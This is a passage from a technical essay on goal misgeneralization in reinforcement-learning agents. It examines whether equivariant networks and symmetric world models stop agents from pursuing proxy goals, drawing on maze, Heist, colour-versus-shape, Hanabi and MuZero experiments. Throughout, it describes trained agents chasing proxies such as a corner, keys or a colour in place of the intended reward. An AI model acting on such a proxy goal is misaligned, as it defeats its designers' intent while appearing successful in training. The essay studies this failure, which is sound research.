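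These counts include only cheese on the square where the mouse ends up. In the real game, an episode ends when the mouse touches the cheese, so a mouse that walks two squares right and two squares up would also succeed if the cheese were on any of the three squares it crosses. If the route turns with the grid, including those squares raises the counts to 4 and 16. With either method of counting, the rotations multiply the number of successes by four without making the cheese the goal.

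Adding reflections to the group would not raise the guaranteed number, because reflections also only move the cheese from one corner to another. A larger group extends the guarantee only if it maps training levels to levels that the smaller group did not reach.

The gain also depends on the central start, which every rotation leaves in place. Suppose instead that the mouse always starts in the bottom left corner, in training and in the test, and that a mark on the floor shows the start square. A rotation now moves the start along with the cheese, so they lie in opposite corners in all four levels of GT. "Go to the corner opposite the start" fits all four levels, but in the test it ends on the cheese in 1 case out of 24, the same as "go top right", so the gain disappears. Rotating a test level moves the start out of the bottom left corner, so the result is never another test level. On the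 test levels, an equivariant network can therefore behave in any way an ordinary network can. Reflection in the diagonal through the start does turn some test levels into others, but it leaves the top right corner in place and so doesn't conflict with going there.

Mini and colleagues report that the mouse in Procgen's maze always starts in the bottom left corner. If a designer built left–right reflection symmetry into an agent trained on this maze, the mouse would start in the bottom right corner in the mirrored training levels, and the game never generates levels like that.

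This result is more complicated for an agent without memory. If the picture doesn't show where the mouse started, the agent can't follow a rule about the start, and the symmetry links pictures from different stages of different levels. For example, rotating a picture with the mouse at the top left and the cheese at the top right by 90 degrees counter-clockwise puts the mouse at the bottom left, its usual start, and the cheese at the top left. So if the mouse wandered into the top left corner during training and learned to reach the cheese from there, an equivariant network will also take it from the usual start to cheese at the top left. In the 5 by 5 grid, links like this can raise the number of guaranteed cases from 1 to at most 3, one for each corner other than the start, but in a large maze three corners are a tiny share of the places where the cheese might be.

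An exact symmetry also allows a version of the mixed behaviour that Mini and colleagues found, where the agent goes to the cheese when it is near and towards the top right otherwise. Rotating or reflecting a maze doesn't change how near the cheese is, and "towards the top right" can be replaced with a relative goal, such as "towards the corner nearest the cheese". A policy that switches between the cheese and that corner, depending on distance, is equivariant.

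### Keys and chests

Unlike directions and places, which change under a rotation, an instrumental goal need not refer to space at all. Langosco and colleagues produced such a goal by adapting Heist, a Procgen maze game. In their version, the maze contains keys and chests. The agent adds any key it comes across to its inventory, and opens any chest it comes across if it has a key. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward.

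In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, delaying the reward and lowering the discounted return. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because keys turn up more often than rewards and are correlated with them in training.

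Let R′ be a proxy reward that pays 1 for each key. If g rotates the whole maze with everything in it, a step onto a key remains a step onto a key, so

R′(gs, ga) = R′(s, a).

The game's transitions are symmetric too, so R′ meets the same conditions as the intended reward, and the proof that an equivariant optimal policy exists applies to both. Some equivariant policy therefore collects keys as well as any policy can, and the constraint doesn't rule out key collection. The test levels also lie outside GT, because rotating or reflecting a level doesn't change how many keys and chests it contains.

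The same reasoning applies to every symmetry group that moves objects without changing what they are. A transformation that swapped keys with chests would affect the proxy, but the game doesn't have that symmetry, since opening a chest earns a reward and picking up a key does not.

Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory. Heist displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. This looks like a location proxy, but "go to anything that looks like a key" explains it as well and is equivariant. (A display that stays in one corner while the maze turns also gives away the orientation of the screen, one of several ways in which position information leaks into real agents.)

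### Exclusion and bias

A defender of equivariant networks can reply that this standard is too strict. A constraint might make the intended goal easier to learn without excluding every alternative, and that is enough for the designer if training then usually finds the intended goal.

The open grid with a central start lends this some support. An ordinary network can earn full reward there while ignoring the cheese, by always going to the top right. An equivariant network cannot, because without the cheese the starting picture looks the same after every rotation, so a policy that ignores the cheese must choose its first direction at random. The constraint therefore excludes every policy that both ignores the cheese and reliably goes to the correct corner. To earn full reward, the network must use the cheese's position, and "go to the cheese" may well be simpler to compute from that than "go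 to the corner nearest the cheese". If training favours simpler goals, it could favour the cheese here.

But a network can represent the cheese without making it the goal. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels about halfway through their maze network whose activity tracks the cheese's position. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their activity with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, the most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same position, the action changed in 11%. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value was often enough to send the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. The network therefore represents the cheese and responds to it, but the mouse still often goes to the corner. An equivariant network could likewise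 use the cheese's position to determine which corner to visit.

The two rules earn the same reward on every training level in the grid, so inductive bias determines which one an agent learns. A built-in symmetry is part of that bias, but its net effect on which of the surviving rules the agent learns has to be measured. A direct test would train equivariant and ordinary agents on the central-start grid and count how often each reaches cheese outside the corners. Any advantage the equivariant agents showed beyond the four guaranteed squares would have to come from bias.

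### Conventions between cooperating agents

A built-in symmetry can exclude unwanted policies that training would otherwise find, and experimenters have measured this effect in cooperative games. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have to cooperate with partners they did not train with. Agents usually learn a cooperative game in self-play, with one joint policy controlling all the players. This lets them settle on arbitrary conventions, which fail when the partner has settled on different ones.

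Muglich and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers, nine marked 1 and one marked 0.9. Two players each choose a lever, and if they choose the same one, they receive the amount written on it. In self-play, the agents can settle on any of the nine levers marked 1 and score 1 every time, but two players who trained separately and settled at random will agree only one time in nine. Swapping the nine levers with one another leaves the situation unchanged, so an equivariant policy must give all nine the same probability. This restriction on self-symmetric situations hardly matters in a maze, but here it is all that rules out settling on one of the nine. If both players choose among the nine at random, they score 1/9 on average, whereas choosing the lever marked 0.9 scores 0.9 every time. The best equivariant policy is therefore to choose that lever, and players who trained separately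 will always agree if they both follow it.

The main experiments used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and exchange limited hints about colour and rank. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes too many mistakes scores 0. Relabelling the five colours doesn't change the game, so the colour symmetries form a group of 5! = 120 permutations. Muglich and colleagues built in only a subgroup of 5 or 10 permutations, because their method takes more computation for larger groups. They averaged the outputs of a whole network over the relabellings, much as van der Pol and colleagues averaged the weights of a single layer.

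The baseline in the first comparison was other-play, which relabels the colours at random for each partner during training but leaves the network unconstrained. Muglich and colleagues trained ten agents for each subgroup, relabelling within that subgroup during training and averaging over it afterwards. All the agents scored about 23.9 with the partners they had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, over 5,000 games per pair, the other-play agents averaged 15.32, those with 5 permutations 15.45, and those with 10 permutations 16.08. The share of games that scored 0 was 30.8% for other-play, 24.3% with 5 permutations, and 19.7% with 10. The differences in average score are no larger than about one standard error, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

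The second comparison is stronger because it used the same agents before and after the change to their networks. Muglich and colleagues took agents trained by four different methods and averaged their networks over the relabellings without further training. The table gives average scores, with the networks averaged over 10 permutations.

| Training method | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner | Unfamiliar partner, after averaging |
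|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoding | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.15 | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.20 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The improvement was statistically significant at the 1% level for the first three methods and at the 10% level for off-belief learning, which had little room to improve. The other-play agents improved even though they had trained on all 120 relabellings, which suggests that this training had not made them fully equivariant.

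Muglich and colleagues also examined the agents' conventions. One agent trained by independent Q-learning had learned that a hint about the fourth colour meant the partner should discard its first card. After averaging, the agent's responses to hints became more consistent. The orbit argument explains this by showing that no colour can keep a meaning of its own. Discarding the first card is the same action whatever the colours are called, so if a hint about one colour leads to it, a hint about any other colour must lead to it in the correspondingly relabelled situation.

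These agents do not misgeneralize a goal in the strict sense, since they all pursue a high score. The constraint also works differently here than in the corner maze, where it extends behaviour to levels that training never generates. Hanabi deals all five colours in every game, so relabelling the colours in a training situation usually gives another training situation, and GT is hardly larger than T. Within T, the constraint rules out policies that earn nearly full marks in training but treat equivalent colours differently.

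Much of the incompatibility remains. Agents trained by simplified action decoding lose more than 21 points when they change partners, and averaging recovers about one of those points. This may be partly because the averaging covers only 10 of the 120 colour relabellings. Muglich and colleagues also point out that averaging over very different responses can produce nearly random play. Equivariance doesn't exclude this, since a policy that always acts at random is perfectly equivariant. But even averaging over all 120 relabellings would leave many conventions in place, because they already treat all colours alike. Examples are "a hint about any colour means play your newest card" and "a hint about rank 1 means discard your oldest card". Two agents that settled on different conventions of this sort would still misunderstand each other.

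## Colour and shape as proxy goals

Rotating or reflecting a maze doesn't change the colours or shapes of the objects in it, just as it doesn't change which objects are keys. A spatial symmetry therefore cannot stop an agent from learning to pursue yellow things when its designer wanted it to pursue lines. To exclude a colour proxy, the designer needs a symmetry that acts on colours.

### The line and the gem

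In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They placed the line at random in each maze so that its position could not serve as a proxy. In the test mazes, they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the path to the gem ran through the red line). In training, the agent would earn the same reward by going to yellow things as by going to lines, so its preference for the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted it to go to lines.

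The result is weaker than it looks, because the agent can sometimes see only one of the objects, and going to that one doesn't show a preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent sees a 512×512 image shrunk to 64×64, which leaves each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

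Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. The maze always has 5×5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent can get round either object. The objects have pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of the original's 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels.

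They tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, and a random agent took 96. Because a competent agent steps on the other object by accident about 20% of the time, they counted a rate of 80% as a full preference.

Most of the agents were competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many of the same agents chose it over the yellow gem. The forum post *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter account of the study, highlights two fully competent agents with different preferences. The agent with seed 3016 preferred the green line, and the agent with seed 3472 preferred the gem. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem, and some became less competent.

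### One channel out of three

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the objects look like this in the three channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
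| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

An agent can find the training line using only the red channel or only the green channel. If it uses only green and has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it can't see the line and goes to the gem. If the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both and may pick the line because the shape is familiar. The same agent then seems to follow colour in the first test and shape in the second.

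Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that agents had responded differently to red and green lines because the background textures were uneven across the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the difference mostly disappeared. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the channel explanation predicts. In a linear regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second.

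That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it must have been sensitive to shape as well. Another result fits the explanation badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the goal, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly. These objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the agents' preferences must have come from shape or from the green channel, where the goal had never appeared. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this result.

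They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. At that rate, a researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing this behaviour.

### Preferences across training stages

In the newer study by Brown and Young, shape usually affected the agents' behaviour more than colour did. The mazes had 8×8 squares, and the goal was one of twelve objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained 298 agents: 12 on one goal each, 96 on two goals in succession, and 190 with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

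Each agent then faced all 276 pairs that can be formed from 24 objects, including objects in a new colour (green) and two new shapes, with 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(V(B) − V(A))).

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The predicted favourite was correct in 89.73% of cases, excluding near-ties. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores.

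To explain where the scores come from, Brown and Young model an object's value as the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal as a whole is valuable enough, and some features rise faster than others. The fitted strengths of the features that appeared in training goals were:

- shapes: cross 8.9, ring 6.1, plus 6.1, diamond 3.5
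- colours: blue 4.8, red 4.5, black 1.6.

Black, the weakest of the colours, is also the colour of the walls. Shape has the advantage on average, but not for every agent. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

The model also accounts for what happens in a second training stage. Let K(x, y) be the amount by which training on feature x tends to raise feature y, so that K(x, x) is the strength of x. For an object, add up the entries for all its features. If a goal g has value V(g) when a stage begins, and training continues until the value reaches a level c, then the value of each feature f changes by

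(c − V(g)) × K(f, g) / K(g, g).

The fitted value of c is 1.43. Starting every feature at zero, which is slightly simpler than the fitted model, the formula gives these values:

| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

After the first stage, the agent values red, so it assigns a red cross a value of 0.60 before it has trained on one. The second stage therefore adds less, and the value of "cross" ends at about a third of what it would have been without the first stage. The value of "diamond" hardly falls, because no reward in the second stage depends on how the agent treats diamonds.

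Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their trained agents. Features shared between the training stages grew stronger and held back the new ones. When the stages shared no features, the old values still persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds.

Using only the training history, the model correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in 79% of pairs, not counting episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage was right in 72% of pairs, and one that ignored the order of the stages was right in 79%. The goals an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order, although order made a clear difference when two goals shared a feature.

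### Why the two results differ

Brown and Young connect the strength of shape as a proxy goal to earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that chose the yellow gem also used convolutional networks.

Object size probably explains part of the difference from the original experiment. Brown and Young drew each square with 16×16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring. In the largest Procgen mazes, a visible line or gem was only one to four coloured pixels, so there was little shape to learn. But the squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze were about 13 pixels wide, so size does not explain the difference from their result.

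The background may affect whether an agent follows colour or shape. On black, a red object appears only in the red channel, so an agent that relies on another channel misses it. Brown and Young's open squares can't have been black, because their agents learned to find black objects. If the squares were white or light grey, a red cross and a blue cross would look like the same dark cross in the green channel, so an agent using that channel would recognize the shape but see no difference in colour. This is an inference from how the pictures are made, and neither study tested it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did train some agents on grey backgrounds, where every line shows in all three channels. The difference in results between red and green lines disappeared, but many more agents lost competence.

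The studies also differ in network, shapes and number of seeds. Brown and Young trained only once on each sequence of goals, so they could find tendencies that hold across many sequences but could not see identical training produce opposite preferences.

### Recolouring as a symmetry

The simplest colour symmetry permutes the three channels. There are six permutations, and they sort the pure colours into four orbits: red, green and blue; yellow, cyan and magenta; white; and black. A move in a maze has no colour, so the transformation leaves actions unchanged and an equivariant policy is simply invariant:

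π(a | gs) = π(a | s).

Suppose the walls, floor and mouse are all shades of grey, so permuting the colour channels recolours only the goal object. An agent trained on a yellow line must then treat cyan and magenta lines the same way, which excludes the goal "go to yellow things and ignore cyan ones". But no permutation turns yellow into red, because yellow fills two channels and red only one. The goal "go to the object that fills the most channels" is invariant under these permutations, and an agent with that goal would earn full reward in training and pick the yellow gem over the red line. This symmetry therefore doesn't rule out the failure that Langosco and colleagues observed.

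In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) treat a pixel's red, green and blue values as a point in space and a change of hue as a rotation about the diagonal on which the greys lie. They mostly used three rotations, spaced 120 degrees apart. These cycle red, green and blue, so they are three of the six channel permutations and do not connect red with yellow either.

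Smaller rotations about the same diagonal do not take pure red exactly to pure yellow. They preserve the sum of the three values, which is 1 for pure red and 2 for pure yellow. Turning red by 60 degrees gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), and since no pixel can have a negative value, the software clips this to a dark yellow, (2/3, 2/3, 0). Lengyel and colleagues note that clipping makes the symmetry only approximate. To put red and yellow in one orbit, a designer can define the shift on the usual colour wheel, where 60 degrees takes pure red exactly to pure yellow, or include changes of brightness in the group. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends colour equivariance from hue to saturation and luminance.

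Experiments on image classifiers show that the benefit depends closely on which rotations the group contains. On photographs of flowers, an ordinary network was about 67% accurate and one built with the three hue rotations was about 68% accurate. Averaged over test pictures with hue shifts of every size, their accuracy fell to 13% and 33%, respectively. The second network was most accurate at shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees, the three rotations built into it.

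Even a group that connects all six pure hues still allows relative colour as a proxy goal if it recolours the whole picture at once. One such recolouring turns a yellow gem and a red line into a green gem and a yellow line. An invariant agent that chose the gem in the first maze must choose it in the second, so it can't be pursuing yellow. But it may be pursuing whichever object is one step further round the colour wheel or, in a maze with coloured walls, whichever object contrasts with the walls in a particular way. The recolouring preserves these relations between colours, just as a reflection preserves "away from the start".

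To exclude goals based on colour, the symmetry has to recolour each object separately. The maze with a yellow gem and a red line is then in the same orbit as one with a red gem and a yellow line in the same places. The agent must go to the same place in both, so colour can no longer affect its choice. Lengyel and colleagues report a related advantage of their layers, which handle different hues in different parts of an image. Yet this symmetry doesn't make the agent pursue lines, because it never saw a gem in training and "go to the nearest object that isn't a wall" fits the training levels as well as "go to the line" does.

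An experiment with Hanabi, a card game in which players give hints about colour and rank, suggests what may happen when agents cannot use one cue. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with other-play, which relabels the colours at random, tended to settle on conventions about rank, such as hinting a card's rank to tell the partner to play it. The relabelling was part of the training, not the architecture, but in both cases agents have to rely on some other feature in place of colour.

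### When the designer wants colour

The larger the group of recolourings, the fewer goals the agent can pursue. An agent that must ignore the colour of each object can't learn to collect ripe fruit and leave unripe fruit of the same shape, however much reward it gets for doing so. This reward depends on colour, which breaks the symmetry, so the policies the agent can learn may not include a good one.

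Lengyel and colleagues measured how much accuracy colour invariance loses in a classification task where colour matters. Their networks had to name both the digit in a picture and its colour (red, green or blue), with few training examples for some combinations. A colour-equivariant network reached 91% accuracy and an ordinary one 72%. Two colour-invariant networks reached 24% and 29%, about what a network would score by recognizing nearly every digit and guessing the colour.

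The equivariant network succeeded because its answers include colours. Recolouring a red 3 as green should change the answer from "red 3" to "green 3". A maze agent outputs only moves, which have no colour to change. One remedy is to include the target colour in the input and recolour it together with the picture, much as Tangri and colleagues rotate a robot's goal together with the scene. The agent can then pursue yellow when instructed to, and if it does, it must pursue red when yellow is changed to red in both the maze and the instruction.

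### Ties that the seed would break

Exchanging the red and green channels leaves a yellow line unchanged. If the rest of the picture is grey, training on yellow lines favours neither channel, and nor do random starting weights on average. Across many seeds, agents that rely on red should be about as common as agents that rely on green, but any one agent may rely heavily on one channel. Brown and Young used a symmetry of this kind when they left out blue goals in the second stage, reasoning that blue and red each occupy one channel and the results would mirror each other.

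Building the swap of red and green into the network makes every individual agent symmetric. If a maze has a red line at P and a green line at Q, swapping the colours must leave the agent's behaviour exactly the same. An agent that goes to P in the original maze therefore also goes to P in the swapped one, choosing red once and green once. Over all such pairs of mazes, the agent chooses each colour exactly half the time, whatever its seed, so it has no preference between them.

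The indifferent agent can still act deterministically by always going to the nearer line, because the symmetry here leaves its moves unchanged. In the lever game of Muglich and colleagues, the symmetry exchanged the actions themselves, so an equivariant player had to choose equal levers with equal probability.

But symmetry doesn't ensure that the agent is decisive. Suppose a designer takes a finished agent that heads for green with probability 0.95 at every step, and makes it symmetric by averaging its action probabilities over the two versions of each picture. In a corridor with green at one end and red at the other, one version favours left and the other favours right, so the average is 0.5 each way. The agent now wanders at random, and if it starts in the middle, n squares from either end, it needs n² steps on average to reach one of them. Averaging has removed its preference between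 the colours, but also much of its competence. From five squares away, it needs 25 steps on average, while the original agent needed between five and six.

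## World models with built-in or learned symmetries

An agent with a world model learns to predict the outcomes and rewards of its actions, and it plans with these predictions. Its designer can build a symmetry into every part of the model, including the part that predicts reward. The planner pursues whatever that part assigns reward to, so that part can encode a proxy goal even when the rest of the model is accurate. The designer can instead have the model learn the symmetry during training, using the rewards to determine which situations are equivalent. If the coin is always at the end wall in the training levels, a model trained this way can leave out the coin altogether.

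### Equivariant MuZero

MuZero is a planning agent from DeepMind that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. An encoder turns the current picture into a latent state, which is a set of arrays of numbers. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Three smaller networks, called heads, take the latent state as input: the reward head predicts the reward for the next step, the value head predicts the total reward still to come, and the policy head predicts which actions are promising. A tree search uses the model to try out sequences of actions. *Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) built symmetry under the four quarter-turn rotations of a grid into all of these parts.

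Let R be a clockwise turn by 90 degrees. The encoder applies one ordinary network h to four rotated copies of the picture s:

E(s) = (h(s), h(Rs), h(R²s), h(R³s)) = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄).

If the maze makes a quarter turn, the encoder produces the same four arrays in the order (z₂, z₃, z₄, z₁). Because rotating the maze shifts the list, the other parts of the model only have to respect that shift.

The transition model applies one network τ to each array, paired with the action as it appears in that copy:

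T(z, a) = (τ(z₁, a), τ(z₂, Ra), τ(z₃, R²a), τ(z₄, R³a)).

A looser version gives τ all four arrays each time, in shifted order, so that the copies can exchange information. The policy head averages over the copies:

P(a | z) = [p(a | z₁) + p(Ra | z₂) + p(R²a | z₃) + p(R³a | z₄)] / 4.

To check that this is equivariant, we compute the probability of Ra in the turned maze. The list is now (z₂, z₃, z₄, z₁), so the terms are p(Ra | z₂), p(R²a | z₃), p(R³a | z₄) and p(R⁴a | z₁). Since R is a quarter turn, R⁴a = a, and these are the original four terms in a different order.

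In the journal version of the paper, Deac and colleagues made the reward and value heads sums of the same kind:

r(z, a) = ρ(z₁, a) + ρ(z₂, Ra) + ρ(z₃, R²a) + ρ(z₄, R³a)

V(z) = v(z₁) + v(z₂) + v(z₃) + v(z₄).

Turning the maze and the action together only reorders the terms, so both heads are invariant. (In an earlier version, Deac and colleagues added the four arrays first and applied a single network to the sum.)

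### Why the search keeps the symmetry

MuZero doesn't take its actions straight from the policy head. It runs many simulations inside the model, and for each latent state z and action a it stores a visit count N(z, a) and an average return Q(z, a). At every simulated step it tries the action with the largest value of

Q(z, a) + P(a | z) × c(z) / (1 + N(z, a)),

where c(z) depends only on the total number of visits to z. The formula favours actions that have paid well so far and promising actions that the search has seldom tried.

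Deac and colleagues prove by induction that this search is equivariant if all the networks have the right symmetry. If one search runs in a maze and another in the turned maze, every N and Q starts at zero in both. If, after t simulations, each turned pair of state and action still has the same N and Q as the original pair, then every term in the formula has the same value for both pairs. The second search therefore picks the turned version of the first search's action, and the transition model takes it to the turned latent state. This repeats at every step of the simulation. The simulated return adds up invariant rewards and an invariant value, so both searches update Q by the same amount, and the numbers still correspond after t + 1 simulations.

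The argument fails if two actions tie and the program settles the tie by a fixed rule. Suppose up and left tie, and the program takes whichever comes first in a list that begins with up. After a clockwise quarter turn, the tie is between right and up. The program goes up again, although the symmetry requires right. Deac and colleagues therefore break ties at random. MuZero also draws its actual moves at random, with probabilities based on the visit counts, so the agent's runs in a maze and in its rotated copy can differ even though the probabilities match.

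A planner can consider every action when there are only four, but a robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so its planner has to sample some. Zhao, Howell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a finite random sample breaks the symmetry even when every network respects it. If the scene is rotated, the planner generally won't sample the rotated versions of the actions it sampled for the original scene. They fix this by adding every transformed version of each sampled action, so that the sample consists of whole orbits. With this change and equivariant networks, a planning agent came close to the best possible reward two to three times faster than the ordinary version on several control tasks.

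### Seen, rotated and new maps

Deac and colleagues trained agents on two maze games, using five maps of 14×14 squares for MiniPacman and 500 mazes for Chaser, a similar but visually richer game from Procgen. They tested each agent on its training maps with random starting positions, on rotated copies of those maps, and on new maps, with three random seeds for each version.

In MiniPacman, the equivariant agent got as much reward on the rotated maps as on the original ones, and it also did well on the new maps, while the ordinary MuZero's reward dropped sharply on both. The agent with built-in symmetry also did best in Chaser. It used an ordinary policy head there because the game's set of actions is more complicated, so the proof doesn't cover that agent.

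The proof predicts the result on the rotated maps because they belong to GT, the training situations together with all their transformed versions. The proof does not cover new maps, where the advantage of restricting the model is an empirical finding. Deac and colleagues measured that advantage in reward, and they did not train on levels where a proxy goal would have earned the same reward as the intended one, so the better results may reflect only better skill.

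Replacing only the MiniPacman agent's policy head with an ordinary one made little difference, but replacing only its encoder brought the agent down to the level of an ordinary MuZero. The definitions explain why, since the later parts respect shifts of the list but an ordinary encoder doesn't turn a rotation of the maze into a shift. With such an encoder, symmetry in the rest of the model excludes no policy.

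The differences between the agents shrank when Deac and colleagues trained them all on at least 20 times more maps. Extra levels can make up for a missing symmetry if they include the variation the symmetry would have covered. For example, a hundred varied mazes contain passages running in every direction. Extra levels of the corner maze would not make up for a missing symmetry, because the cheese is at the top right in all of them.

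### Recent symmetric world models

*SWAP* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds left–right reflection symmetry into the world model of a four-legged robot and adds an equivariant actor and an invariant critic. The latent state consists of pairs of numbers, and mirroring the scene swaps the numbers in each pair. In simulation, the robots trained on boxes, stairs and gaps that were always higher on the left, then were tested on the mirror image of this terrain. The fully symmetric robot kept a high success rate, and so did one with a symmetric world model but an ordinary actor and critic. A robot with no built-in symmetry did worse, especially on difficult terrain, as did one whose training only penalized asymmetric behaviour. On the mirrored terrain, the error in reconstructing the depth camera's image rose sharply without the built-in symmetry but only slightly with it.

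As in the corner maze, these agents trained on only one side of each mirrored pair. But each robot's goal is to follow a commanded velocity, which it receives as an input. Lan and colleagues mirror this command along with the scene. This gives the agent little opportunity to learn a different goal, so the experiment mainly tests skill.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes another model that receives its goal as an input. The model predicts future latent states without reconstructing pictures. It trained on situations oriented between 0 and 90 degrees, and it plans by minimizing the distance

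‖E(s) − E(s′)‖

between the codes of the current state s and the goal state s′. Rotating both states rotates both codes and leaves the distance unchanged, so the planning cost is invariant at every angle, including those that never occurred in training. The symmetric model had 37,000 parameters, compared with 167,000 for the ordinary one, and predicted about equally well on the training angles. Supplying the goal as a state avoids having to learn it from rewards, but the distance depends only on what the encoder keeps. If an encoder of this kind ignored the cheese, moving the cheese in the goal state would not change the plan.

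*Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) extends equivariance to motion in scenes the agent only partly sees. The model's predictions stayed stable far beyond the length of its training sequences, though the tests used controlled settings with rigid movements and known actions. None of these studies examined whether a symmetric model had learned the intended reward.

### A symmetric reward head with the wrong goal

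An invariant reward head can predict a reward for entering any corner. In the open 5×5 grid, the mouse starts in the centre and the cheese is always at the top right in training. Suppose the inner network ρ in the reward head of Deac and colleagues outputs 1 if the step enters the top right corner of its copy of the maze, and 0 otherwise. Each corner of the grid is at the top right in exactly one of the four copies, so the sum of ρ's outputs over the copies is 1 for a step into any corner.

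Exploration would correct this head, because the mouse would earn nothing in the three empty corners. But suppose ρ outputs 1 only if the cheese is also nearer to that corner than to any other. The head now predicts every reward correctly in the training levels and in all their rotated versions, and it is still exactly invariant. If the cheese is one square diagonally from the centre, towards the top-right corner, the head predicts a reward for entering that corner and none for reaching the cheese. Networks do learn such errors, as the CoinRun critic did when it valued the end wall and not the coin.

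*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses PlaNet, an earlier planning agent, as an example of planning towards a learned goal. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the rewards that its reward model assigns to the predicted states. A better transition model can therefore make a biased reward model more harmful. Suppose the way to the corner has ten junctions, and the mouse chooses correctly at each with probability 0.9. It then reaches the corner without a wrong turn 35% of the time. If a better transition model raises the probability to 0.99, that rises to 90%. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse with the worse model often gets lost, which is a capability failure, while the mouse with the better model usually goes straight to the corner, which is goal misgeneralization.

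On levels outside GT, symmetry could improve an agent's navigation without correcting its goal. Deac and colleagues found that their equivariant agent performed better on new maps, but equivariance doesn't ensure that a reward head predicts reward correctly when the cheese is in a new place. A designer who adds the symmetry might therefore see fewer mice get lost but more go to the corner instead of the cheese. This follows from the argument, but no experiment has tested it.

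*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that first propose a target and then plan a way to it. It argues that estimating whether the agent can reach each target, and rejecting those it can't reach, should reduce both capability failures and goal misgeneralization. This would help the agent in Heist that spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, since no path leads there, but not the mouse in the corner maze, which can reach the corner.

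### Abstractions learned from rewards

Instead of naming a symmetry in advance, a designer can train the encoder to treat situations alike whenever they are equivalent for the task. The usual definition of "equivalent" is bisimulation. Two states s and t are bisimilar if they belong to the same group in a partition that satisfies

R(s, a) = R(t, a) for every action a

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a) for every action a and every group G.

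Two states can be in the same group only if they have equal rewards and every action leads from each of them to the same groups with the same probabilities. Merging each group into one state gives an MDP homomorphism that keeps the action labels unchanged.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this definition into a training method. Their encoder maps two states to codes z₁ and z₂, and training pushes the distance between the codes towards

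|r₁ − r₂| + γW,

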